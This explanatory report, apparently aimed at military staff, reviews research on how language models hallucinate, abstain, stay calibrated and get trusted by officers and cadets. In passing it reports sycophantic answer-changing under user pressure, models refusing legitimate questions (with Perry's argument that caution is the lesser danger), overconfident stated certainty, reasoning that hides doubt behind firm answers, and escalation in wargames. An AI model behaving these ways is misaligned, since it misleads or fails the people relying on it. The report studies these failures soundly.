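The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 gives far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5, mostly because it knows more. But when it doesn't get a question right, it has usually guessed instead of abstaining. GPT-6 Astra seems more cautious. Its accuracy is at most 65%, since the three highest places belong to Claude models, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions and abstained on at least 14%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 60% or lower.

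The distinction matters to the commander because training a model on more text may improve its answers about the brigade's history and equipment, but last night's position has to come from reports. If there are no reports, the danger is that the model will guess. Connecting it to a search system helps if the answer can be found. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search fails, scoring answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing.

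A low hallucination rate can mislead too. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 1%. A model that never answered would score 0% but be useless, so a buyer has to read the rate together with the accuracy.

### Knowing how sure to be

Kalai and colleagues explain model calibration with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. To test a language model, an evaluator groups its answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. If the model gave 100 locations with 90% confidence and only 70 were right, it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

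The staff needs forecasts that are well calibrated and that also rise before attacks. If the enemy attacks on one day in five, a model that puts the chance of attack at 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. They note that later training can worsen calibration because it optimizes for other goals. The GPT-4 results concern the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, but an officer reads a sentence, and the confidence it expresses may not match the model's internal probabilities. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which confidence expressed in words was a poor guide to uncertainty, and one in which further training improved it. Even when a model uses "likely" accurately, the officer may take it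 to mean a different probability.

Evaluators can avoid the problem of wording by testing what a model does at different confidence thresholds. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. If the instructions require 90% confidence, fewer than about one in ten of the model's answers should be wrong. At 50%, the model should answer more questions and make more mistakes. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave this way. The test would be particularly useful to a headquarters, since a drone flight and an artillery strike call for different thresholds.

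### Abstaining

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. The model passes if its response contains a request for the weight, a note that the weight is missing or a statement such as "I don't know." The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A second language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

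Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models abstain when a question can't be answered. A commander's question about where a brigade is could be unanswerable in several of the ways they tested. The brigade may have moved since the model was trained, the question may not specify a day, or nobody may know the answer. Performance ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered. Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as with 405 billion. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, but the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

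They also found that reasoning models did worse. Developers train these models to work through a problem in writing before answering, which has made them much better at mathematics and science. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were derived from, and letting them reason for longer generally made them worse at abstaining. Some invented the missing information. Others expressed doubt in their working and then gave a firm answer, so an officer who read only the conclusion would have missed it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

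Some newer models still have this problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, using 6,069 pairs of a picture and an instruction for a robot. The best of six models abstained 39.0% of the time. Within the GPT-5.4 family, smaller models did about as well as larger ones, and more reasoning effort reduced abstention. The models did best when the instruction mentioned an object that was not in the picture, but they abstained on only 41.3% of those tasks. They abstained on 2.6% of tasks where the instruction could refer to more than one object. An order to "watch the bridge" in a valley with two bridges is ambiguous in the same way, and a model that silently picks one may leave the other unwatched.

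The models available in autumn 2026 differ widely. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic, each with an option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Each model answered each version three times, at high reasoning effort.

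When the right answer was available, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra abstained 63.0% of the time and its GPT-5.6 Sol 0.2%. Three Claude models abstained between 36% and 49% of the time, and two Gemini models about 6%. High reasoning effort evidently does not prevent a model from abstaining, and the company that made a model is a poor predictor of whether it will abstain.

Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With no right answer available, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a wrong one on about 98% of questions, and Astra did so on about 26%.

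Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as an error when the right answer is listed, which is debatable. The models were not given the research papers, and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer should abstain whether or not the right answer is listed. Such a model also cannot detect that the right answer has been removed. The small increase may therefore be partly due to the models' limited knowledge of Arctic science, and would probably be larger on a subject they had learned well.

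The published figures are enough to estimate how the two OpenAI models would do under different marking. The results, rounded to whole numbers, are for 100 questions that include the right answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right-or-wrong marking | Marking with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 34 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58 | −68 |

Sol looks much better than Astra when answers are simply marked right or wrong. When the marking requires 75% confidence, Astra is far ahead, because it was right about 92% of the time when it chose to answer. A commander about to order a strike would want Astra. An analyst looking for leads might prefer Sol, which finds 24 more right answers, if someone has time to check everything it suggests. The estimate depends on the questions being sound. Language models wrote and checked them, no Arctic specialist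 reviewed a sample, and some of Astra's abstentions may have been sensible responses to bad questions.

### Correcting a false premise

Correcting a false premise (adversarial factuality) is closely related to abstention, but the model has to do more than admit ignorance. If a commander asks when a brigade crossed a river that it never crossed, answering "I don't know when it crossed" leaves the commander believing that it did.

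In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models make up information about things that do not exist. They invented more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then asked models about the invented terms and names, and counted any information a model gave about them as a hallucination.

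Six widely used open models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether something existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, a wording that assumes it exists. A staff officer can apply this result by asking whether any report says the brigade crossed the river before asking when it crossed.

The six models also differed widely, from 7.3% for the smallest Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3. Models that more often declined to answer about invented things also tended to decline more often about real ones, so Llama's low figure may partly reflect general caution. Larger models, reasoning models and models specialised in medicine or law often did no better than small general ones. The most advanced models in the study were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, both from 2025, so its results do not show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would do.

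Some of the invented names may resemble real ones. One example is "Battle for Wagner", and Union troops fought for Fort Wagner, in South Carolina, in 1863. A model that described that battle would be making a reasonable guess at what the user meant, but the test would count its answer as a hallucination. A military version of the test would need subject experts to check the names.

### Keeping to an answer under pressure

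An evaluator can measure sycophancy by asking the same questions with and without the user's opinion and counting how many answers change. The percentage-change score that Perry cites works roughly this way. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right when the user expresses no view. If the evaluator then adds a mistaken opinion to every question and the model gets only 120 of those 160 right, it has changed a quarter of its correct answers to wrong ones.

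The test also has to include correct opinions, because a model that always agrees with the user will appear to improve when the user is right, even though its judgment is no better. The evidence must stay the same throughout. The model should take it into account if the commander adds that a patrol saw the brigade's vehicles heading south, but not if he adds only that he has always expected a move south.

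A related failure is inconsistency, when a model gives different advice although neither the facts nor the user's wishes have changed. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, found an example when they asked Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, which military documents would benefit from summaries. When they repeated the conversation on another day, Copilot added training exercises, after-action reviews and virtual-reality simulations to its list. They saw no reason for the change and called the lack of consistency a major concern. However, the longer list does not contradict the shorter one, and two conversations are too few to measure how often the advice changes.

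Copilot's advice also shifted within conversations. It first recommended language models for wargames, but after further questions it acknowledged that such models produce nonsense and have trouble analysing complex scenarios. It recommended them for following a battle in real time, and later described them as better suited to long-term analysis. The later answers were more sensible, so the questioning may have drawn out better advice. But a sycophantic model would also have changed its advice when the user expressed doubt. To distinguish between these explanations, Johansson and Riihonen would have had to challenge some of Copilot's good advice as well and see whether it changed.

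Repeating a question is an easy way to catch some hallucinations. DeepSeek gave three different dates for one person's birthday, which showed that it was guessing, and a model that places the brigade in a different town each time is probably guessing too. But consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. A model that names the same town five times may have found it in a reliable report, or it may be repeating one mistake.

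Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the same answer. The robustness scores Perry uses measure similarity in meaning, so two plans that agree on the terrain, the enemy's strength and the supply routes would probably score as very similar even if one recommends attacking and the other recommends against it. A test of military advice should compare the recommended courses of action first and the supporting text afterwards. The stakes can be high, since Johansson and Riihonen also point to research in which unpredictable language models escalated conflicts in wargames.

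### Refusing legitimate questions

A model abstains when it lacks the information to answer, but it may refuse a question it could answer because it was trained to treat the subject as dangerous. To measure needless refusal, an evaluator collects questions that military staff may properly ask and counts how many the model declines. A person should also read the responses, because a page of general safety advice can amount to a refusal without containing the word "no".

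Perry regards excessive caution as the lesser danger. He argues that a human can override a cautious model, while a reckless one might do something that nobody can undo. An officer can reject a cautious recommendation, but if the model refuses to answer, there is nothing to override. Someone then has to find the answer another way, and there may not be time for that during an operation.

Refusal rates are also easy to misread. A model that declines 30 of 100 questions may have behaved perfectly if 30 of them asked for secrets the user had no right to see, but it failed on nearly a third of its work if all 100 were legitimate. The overall refusal rate is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to report separate rates for legitimate questions and for those the model should refuse.

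Perry's evidence on refusal and sycophancy comes from TrustLLM, which tested older models on civilian prompts, so it is a poor guide to how current models would respond to a military staff. To learn whether a current model would answer legitimate military questions, a headquarters would have to test it on questions from its own staff.

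## How the wording of an answer changes trust

A language model can have the right information and still mislead a commander by how it words its answer. Suppose the reports make it somewhat more likely than not that the enemy brigade will move tonight. "The brigade will move tonight" overstates the evidence, and "movement cannot be ruled out" leaves out that the brigade is more likely to move than to stay.

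### Asking people what they think of the advice

Dubois and Raymond (2024), in *Impact of Language Manipulation on Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, studied wording on the user's side of the exchange. People judged a piece of AI advice before making a decision, and the study varied the language of that judgment step to see whether mentioning trust explicitly changes how much people trust the AI. The abstract does not report the outcome.

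The experiment they extended is almost certainly the one in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, by their supervisors, Humr and Canan (2024). It used a simulated image-labelling system, not a language model. The 192 participants, 149 online workers and 43 students from a graduate school for military officers, played imagery analysts. Each saw 21 labelled images. One group agreed or disagreed with the system's advice, while the other only acknowledged it. After a wait of 5 to 35 seconds, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to AI in future.

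People who had agreed or disagreed were consistently more willing to delegate. The system's accuracy did not justify this, since Humr and Canan had set it at 48% without telling the participants.

They checked whether the question had merely recorded opinions that people form anyway. If it had, the chance of delegating would be the same in both groups, and would follow the ordinary rule for combining probabilities:

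P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate, given agreement) + P(disagree) × P(delegate, given disagreement)

Suppose 60% agree and 70% of those delegate, while 40% disagree and 20% of those delegate. The total is 42% + 8% = 50%, so if the question had no effect, about half of the people who never answered it should delegate too. Humr and Canan counted ratings of 75 or more as delegation and found that the two groups differed at most of the waiting times. They model the difference with quantum probability theory, which adds a term for the effect of asking. Random assignment is enough to show that the question made a difference, even without that theory.

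A planning tool that makes an officer click "agree" before moving on might therefore make the officer more willing to hand over the next decision. In their thesis, Dubois and Raymond ask whether the word "trust" in such a prompt also matters. *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance* (2023), a dissertation from the same school, examines whether asking participants for regular trust ratings alters the reliance that researchers are trying to study.

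Humr and Canan treat willingness to delegate as trust in action, but the participants only stated an intention and faced no consequences if it was a bad one.

### Plain language and framing

Wording can also shift a judgment when the odds stay the same. In an experiment with 274 undergraduates at a university in the southern United States, each read about an operation that might kill civilians, either a strike on a wanted man or the neutralising of explosives in a village. Some read only a briefing dense with military jargon, while others also read a version simplified by an AI tool. The researchers then described the odds as either a 50% chance of success or a 50% chance of failure.

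The researchers ran the study and reported results, although the abstract describes it as a plan. Students found military action more desirable after reading the simplified text (average rating 6.48) than after the jargon (5.74). They also found it more desirable when the odds were worded as chances of success (6.43) than as chances of failure (5.88). Neither change affected whether they chose to act, and the researchers reported no gain in comprehension from the simpler text.

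The comparison of the texts is weak because students in the simplified condition read the briefing twice, once in each form. The second reading alone could have made the operation more appealing. The findings on mental workload are contradictory, with the simplified text scoring higher in the results section and lower in the discussion. The researchers also planned to measure trust in AI but reported no result for it. The study still supports a modest warning that when a staff uses a language model to turn dense reports into plain English, a plan may become more attractive to readers without their understanding it any better.

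### What the model knows and what readers infer

Readers normally see only the prose of an answer, not the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's confidence with the confidence that readers infer.

The researchers tested three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, then had it write an explanation. The 301 participants, American adults recruited online, each read 40 questions with the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

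On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who judged the models' usual performance correctly would still have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

That explanation doesn't account for the other result, which is about telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

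| Model | Using the model's hidden confidence | Using the reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, the model was right 80 times, and the staff got 70% right when it redid the work. If the staff rejects the 25 recommendations it finds least convincing, and tells right answers from wrong ones as well as these readers did, it ends up with about 79 right decisions, slightly fewer than the 80 it would get by accepting everything. If it could see the model's hidden confidence and rejected the 25 lowest, it would get about 83. These estimates assume that confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones.

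In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest responses had about nine and stated only the answer and the degree of certainty. A staff may therefore trust a four-page assessment more than a paragraph based on the same evidence.

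Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's hidden confidence. They kept only the cases where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at spotting wrong answers. This was a simulation on existing responses. Nobody used a system that adjusted its wording, and people might respond differently once they learned how it behaves.

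The participants also knew little about the subjects. They agreed with the model in 82% of their answers to the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An intelligence officer could probably recognise a bad argument about enemy doctrine more often than these participants recognised the model's errors, but expertise helps less with a bare claim about where a brigade was last night.

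### Phrases of certainty and doubt

Readers' estimates are attitudes, so reliance has to be measured separately. In the Rel-A.I. experiment (Zhou et al., 2025), people saw only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, including a phrase expressing some degree of certainty. They then chose between using the completed answer and looking the matter up. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reprints the results for 50 participants and five subjects, from college mathematics to law.

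| Wording | Share of cases in which people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| Strong | 83% to 90% |
| Moderate | 50% to 60% |
| Weak | 6% to 15% |

The ranges cover the five subjects, so the choice of phrase mattered far more than the topic. But the participants couldn't see the rest of the answer. An officer who reads a whole assessment can also consider its evidence, which should weaken the effect of the phrase.

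Wang and Hu examined whether language models could replace the human participants in such tests. In the more careful of their two procedures, the best model was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, so a headquarters that wants to know how its officers react to a phrase will have to ask them.

If readers follow a model's tone this closely, the tone needs to reflect how reliable the answer is, and often it hasn't. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured helpfulness and decisiveness over hedging. It also describes a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. That figure may not hold for current models, but a model that did behave this way would encourage officers to accept its bad recommendations as readily as its good ones.

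References can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak. Research collected in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that people tend to trust answers with references, even irrelevant or invented ones, and usually lose that trust once they check. A staff with time to check only a dozen claims will leave most of the references unchecked.

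### Showing analysts how uncertain a model is

Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, reviewed research on communicating a model's uncertainty to analysts in high-stakes work. They also designed an interview study with analysts at four US national laboratories but had not conducted it, so the report contains no new findings about how analysts react.

In the study in their review that is closest to a headquarters setting, Dhami and colleagues compared verbal and visual expressions of probability in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to the verbal expressions but were inconsistent with every format, so replacing a word such as "likely" with a coloured bar probably won't solve the problem.

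Other research in the review favours explaining why a system is uncertain instead of only stating that it is. One reason is that uncertainty can come from chance in the events themselves or from missing knowledge that someone could collect. If the brigade's commander hasn't decided where to go, another drone flight won't reveal his decision. If he decided yesterday and his lead battalion is already on the road, it might. If an assessment is marked only "uncertain", the staff can't judge whether the flight is worthwhile.

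Disclosing uncertainty may also protect trust after a mistake. Dreslin and Baweja cite a master's thesis in which users lost less trust after a failure if the system had disclosed its uncertainty. This is good when the system is sound, but it could also help a poor system keep its users' trust, so a staff would still have to count the failures.

Whether an answer is worded in the first person also matters. The review describes research in which people perceived "I am certain" differently from "it is uncertain", depending on the speaker's expertise. Steyvers and colleagues used first-person phrases throughout, so their results may not transfer to intelligence assessments, which are more likely to use impersonal phrases such as "it is unlikely that".

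More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues at several levels of a model's answer. Cues on single words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more. With cues on the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. Some people evidently treated the cues as a substitute for checking the answer.

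### One judgment in three wordings

Here is the same invented judgment about the brigade, written in three ways.

| Wording | Text |
|---|---|
| Flat | The brigade will move south tonight. |
| Vague | The brigade could possibly move south tonight, although the situation remains uncertain. |
| Explicit | There is about a 70% chance that the brigade will move south by 0600. Two drone flights since 1800 showed fuel trucks joining its lead battalion, but there are no intercepts to confirm a move. If its bridging company leaves the depot by midnight, the chance rises to 90%. If not, it falls to 30%. |

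The evidence suggests that most readers will act on an answer stated without any uncertainty, whether the probability the model assigns to it but doesn't state is 95% or 55%. If that probability is 70% and the model is well calibrated, they will be wrong three times in ten with no warning.

The vague version should lower both confidence and reliance. Under the conditions of Rel-A.I., wording this weak would lead most people to look for the answer elsewhere, which is a poor outcome if the model had good grounds for a warning. The research offers little evidence of what probability an officer would assign to "could possibly", and the inconsistency that Dhami and colleagues found suggests that two officers might assign different ones.

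The evidence for the explicit version is mixed. The staff can see from its reasons what to check, and the review by Dreslin and Baweja suggests that this helps people adjust their reliance. But it is also by far the longest version, and longer answers raised readers' confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reference to drone flights might have the same effect if nobody looks at the footage. None of these experiments tested a probability, its basis and its conditions together, or studied officers reading intelligence from a language model. Later work did give West Point cadets confidence labels, but in a different kind of task.

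A staff can test a series of explicit judgments for calibration, but it can't test "could possibly", which is compatible with any outcome. It can also check whether the numbers agree with one another. The 70%, 90% and 30% in the example are consistent only if the bridging company has a two-in-three chance of leaving, since 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%. If the model gives that chance as one in ten when asked separately, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

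### Hedging under time pressure

An officer might object that a staff in the middle of a battle can't read a caveat on every line, and that a system that hedges everything is useless to it. The research supports part of this objection, since weak phrases led people to look things up, which a headquarters may have no time to do. Dreslin and Baweja also cite a study in which novices slowed down and thought more analytically when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. That is welcome during planning but could be fatal when a missile is on the way. The US Army War College observes that speed is easy to measure but improvement is not. Buyers may therefore be tempted to favour a system that answers without qualification.

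If a model adds "possibly" to every sentence, the word no longer separates strong judgments from weak ones, and readers will learn to skip it. Hedges should be brief and appear only where a judgment is uncertain. "Brigade moves south by 0600: 70%" is shorter than a vague version of the same forecast, and the reasons can go underneath for readers who have time.

Time pressure also makes the wording matter more, because people who can't check an answer rely on trust. Dreslin and Baweja open their review with the American warship *Vincennes*, which in 1988 shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Officers reported that the aircraft was descending and therefore attacking, while its transponder indicated a commercial flight. Someone could have said in seconds that the signals conflicted, although nobody can know whether that would have changed the decision.

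No one yet knows whether officers would use a bare "70%" well under fire. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that researchers still need to compare how confidence displays and statements of uncertainty affect what people do under realistic stress. In one of the six, after participants saw an AI make errors, their reliance on it fell less than their stated trust did. An exercise that only asked officers whether the percentages had made them more careful could therefore be falsely reassuring. The exercise would also need to set a deadline, include some wrong judgments from the model, and count how many of those the officers acted on.

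## American officers and cadets: stated trust and observed reliance

One study asked officers at the American war colleges how far they would trust hypothetical AI systems. Another observed whether cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed or ignored advice from a supposed algorithm. Neither study used a language model.

### What officers said they would trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to learn what would make them trust AI in strategic deliberations, such as a debate over using force abroad (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The colleges teach experienced officers, some of whom become generals and admirals. Most respondents were between 36 and 55.

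He used a conjoint survey, in which the researcher describes something by a set of attributes, varies all of them at random and asks people to rate each description. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war against a peer adversary in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. One scenario might describe a ground-based system that collects intelligence with maximum precision under partial human control, and another a fully autonomous system that carries out strikes from the air.

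The officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.70 in scenarios with maximum precision and 0.59 in those with moderate precision, a difference of 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale. Because the other attributes varied at random, their effects roughly cancel out, so this difference estimates the effect of precision alone.

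| Attribute | What varied | Reported effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Purpose | Strikes or non-lethal work | +0.07 for intelligence collection instead of strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | +0.11 for maximum instead of moderate |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed or full | −0.09 for full instead of mixed |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upwards | −0.31 for the highest level instead of the lowest |
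| American soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | Trust was lowest, at 0.58, when the system saved fewest |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | +0.05 for high instead of medium |
| Regulation | None, American or international | +0.09 for international instead of none |
| Other users | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust, more than a full point on the five-point scale. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Autonomy mattered most when the system could kill, and combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 0.12.

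The officers wanted some regulation but showed no clear preference between international and American regulation. The average was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant, although Lushenko emphasises international oversight. He also writes that authorisation by Congress increases trust, but his scenarios never varied it. The result can show only that officers who favoured congressional approval tended to give higher ratings, and even that link was weak.

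His description of the officers as sceptics is only partly right. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the scale's midpoint of 0.5. Among the averages he discusses, only the one for the highest level of civilian casualties, at 0.47, fell below the midpoint.

### What the ratings cannot show

The survey is weaker evidence about advice in a war room than its title suggests. The officers rated a "new AI-enabled military technology" described by its platform, degree of precision and casualty count, which sounds much more like a weapon or a drone than an adviser. In a commentary on the survey for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko describes it as a study of AI on the battlefield. He argues in the later article that senior officers probably apply the same considerations at every level of war, but he also cites research in which service members distinguished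 between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

The scenarios also included the outcome, for example that a system killed hundreds of civilians and contributed little to the mission. The officers were therefore judging a result, whereas a commander has to decide whether to trust a model's assessment of an enemy brigade before anyone knows the result. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers made no such decision.

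The sample was small, with nearly 100 officers giving usable responses and more than 800 ratings, according to the Modern War Institute commentary. Lushenko writes there that this was a convenience sample and does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. The officers' answers were fairly stable, since those who saw one scenario twice rated it the same way 87% of the time. Lushenko acknowledges that some random combinations were unrealistic, such as a communications relay that caused civilian casualties, and that an online survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis.

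In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted the systems more than the war college officers did, and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. The survey could not test whether the cadets would therefore follow a machine's bad advice too readily, because it gave them no advice.

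### Identifying an aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave cadets advice and recorded whether they followed it. In May 2025 they invited the 529 cadets taking West Point's compulsory introductory course in international relations, and 236 completed the study for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course points.

The task came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, which were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in that sample who had attended university and were no older than 25.

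Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

1. They learned to tell the two apart by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
3. They then identified ten more, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the easier rounds, something partly hid the aircraft, but a careful participant could still work out the answer. In the harder rounds, at least one feature was completely hidden.
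4. After each answer, most participants saw a recommendation from a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The teammate had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.
5. They kept their answer or changed it.

In one of the nine versions of a round, participants read that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to change their answer. In the other eight, the computer randomized who gave the advice, which description of testing went with it and whether the advice was right.

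Kahn and colleagues label the two descriptions of testing "high confidence" and "low confidence". The descriptions did not indicate how sure the adviser was about a particular aircraft, so the experiment did not test the effect of the phrases of certainty and doubt that a language model might use.

The task resembles a real and dangerous one, deciding whether an aircraft is hostile. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. A soldier operating such a system has seconds to decide. A commander weighing a model's assessment of a brigade usually has longer, but has no chart of three features to check the assessment against.

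### How often people changed their answers

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public.

| Advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The exact rates are uncertain because the summary tables in the same paper give different switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched much less often than the public in both sets of figures.

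Neither group clearly distinguished between human and machine advice. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested, while the public barely responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. Taking a test record seriously is a good habit, and the war college officers' preference for precise systems is consistent with this habit. But in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be right, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. Their response shows that they believed the description, but the experiment could not test whether they would detect a false one.

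The advice was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. Anyone whose first answers were better than that would have done best, on average, to ignore it. Low reliance was therefore a good strategy in this test, and a staff that rejected nearly all the advice would have looked very well calibrated, but the same strategy would be a bad one with an accurate adviser.

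### When the AI was wrong

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people in the easier rounds with AI advice switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Cadets did so in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%.

These percentages understate the problem because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this error. With 236 cadets completing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine versions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice of any kind, which is close to the paper's total of 516. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, they estimated an error rate of 8.3% for cadets (plausible range 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' rate was less than half the public's, but wrong AI advice still misled them about one time in 12.

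The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often cadets corrected a mistake by taking the AI's advice. If the AI was right in half the rounds, cadets received correct advice about 258 times. They failed to switch to the AI's answer in 229 of those rounds, so they corrected an error in about 29.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
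| Changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one | 20 | 143 |
| Changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one (estimate) | 29 | 78 |

The AI's advice probably did the public more harm than good, but for cadets the gains and losses were too close to distinguish, given the uncertainty in the estimate.

During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. If they had been as accurate in the real rounds and had changed answers at random, they would have changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer they corrected. Instead, despite the poor advice, they seem to have corrected at least about as many answers as they spoiled. This is better evidence of calibrated trust than their low rate of switching, because it suggests that they could tell some good advice from bad.

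The finding on algorithm aversion is less useful. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. But their count of rejected advice seems to include people who were right the first time and kept their answer when the AI agreed. If cadets were as accurate as they were in practice, roughly 199 of the 229 cases would be of this kind, and only about 30 would be real rejections of a correction. The published rates therefore can't show whether the two groups differed in aversion.

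Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants who really did reject the machine's advice might have done so because they were confident in their first answer, not because they disliked the machine. They suggest measuring trust before and after the advice to separate these two explanations.

### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the theme of its 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets scored 0.53 on a scale of AI knowledge, compared with 0.27 for the public. They also had more experience with AI and were more likely to be studying science or engineering. Kahn and colleagues think this education probably helps explain the result, but say they cannot prove it.

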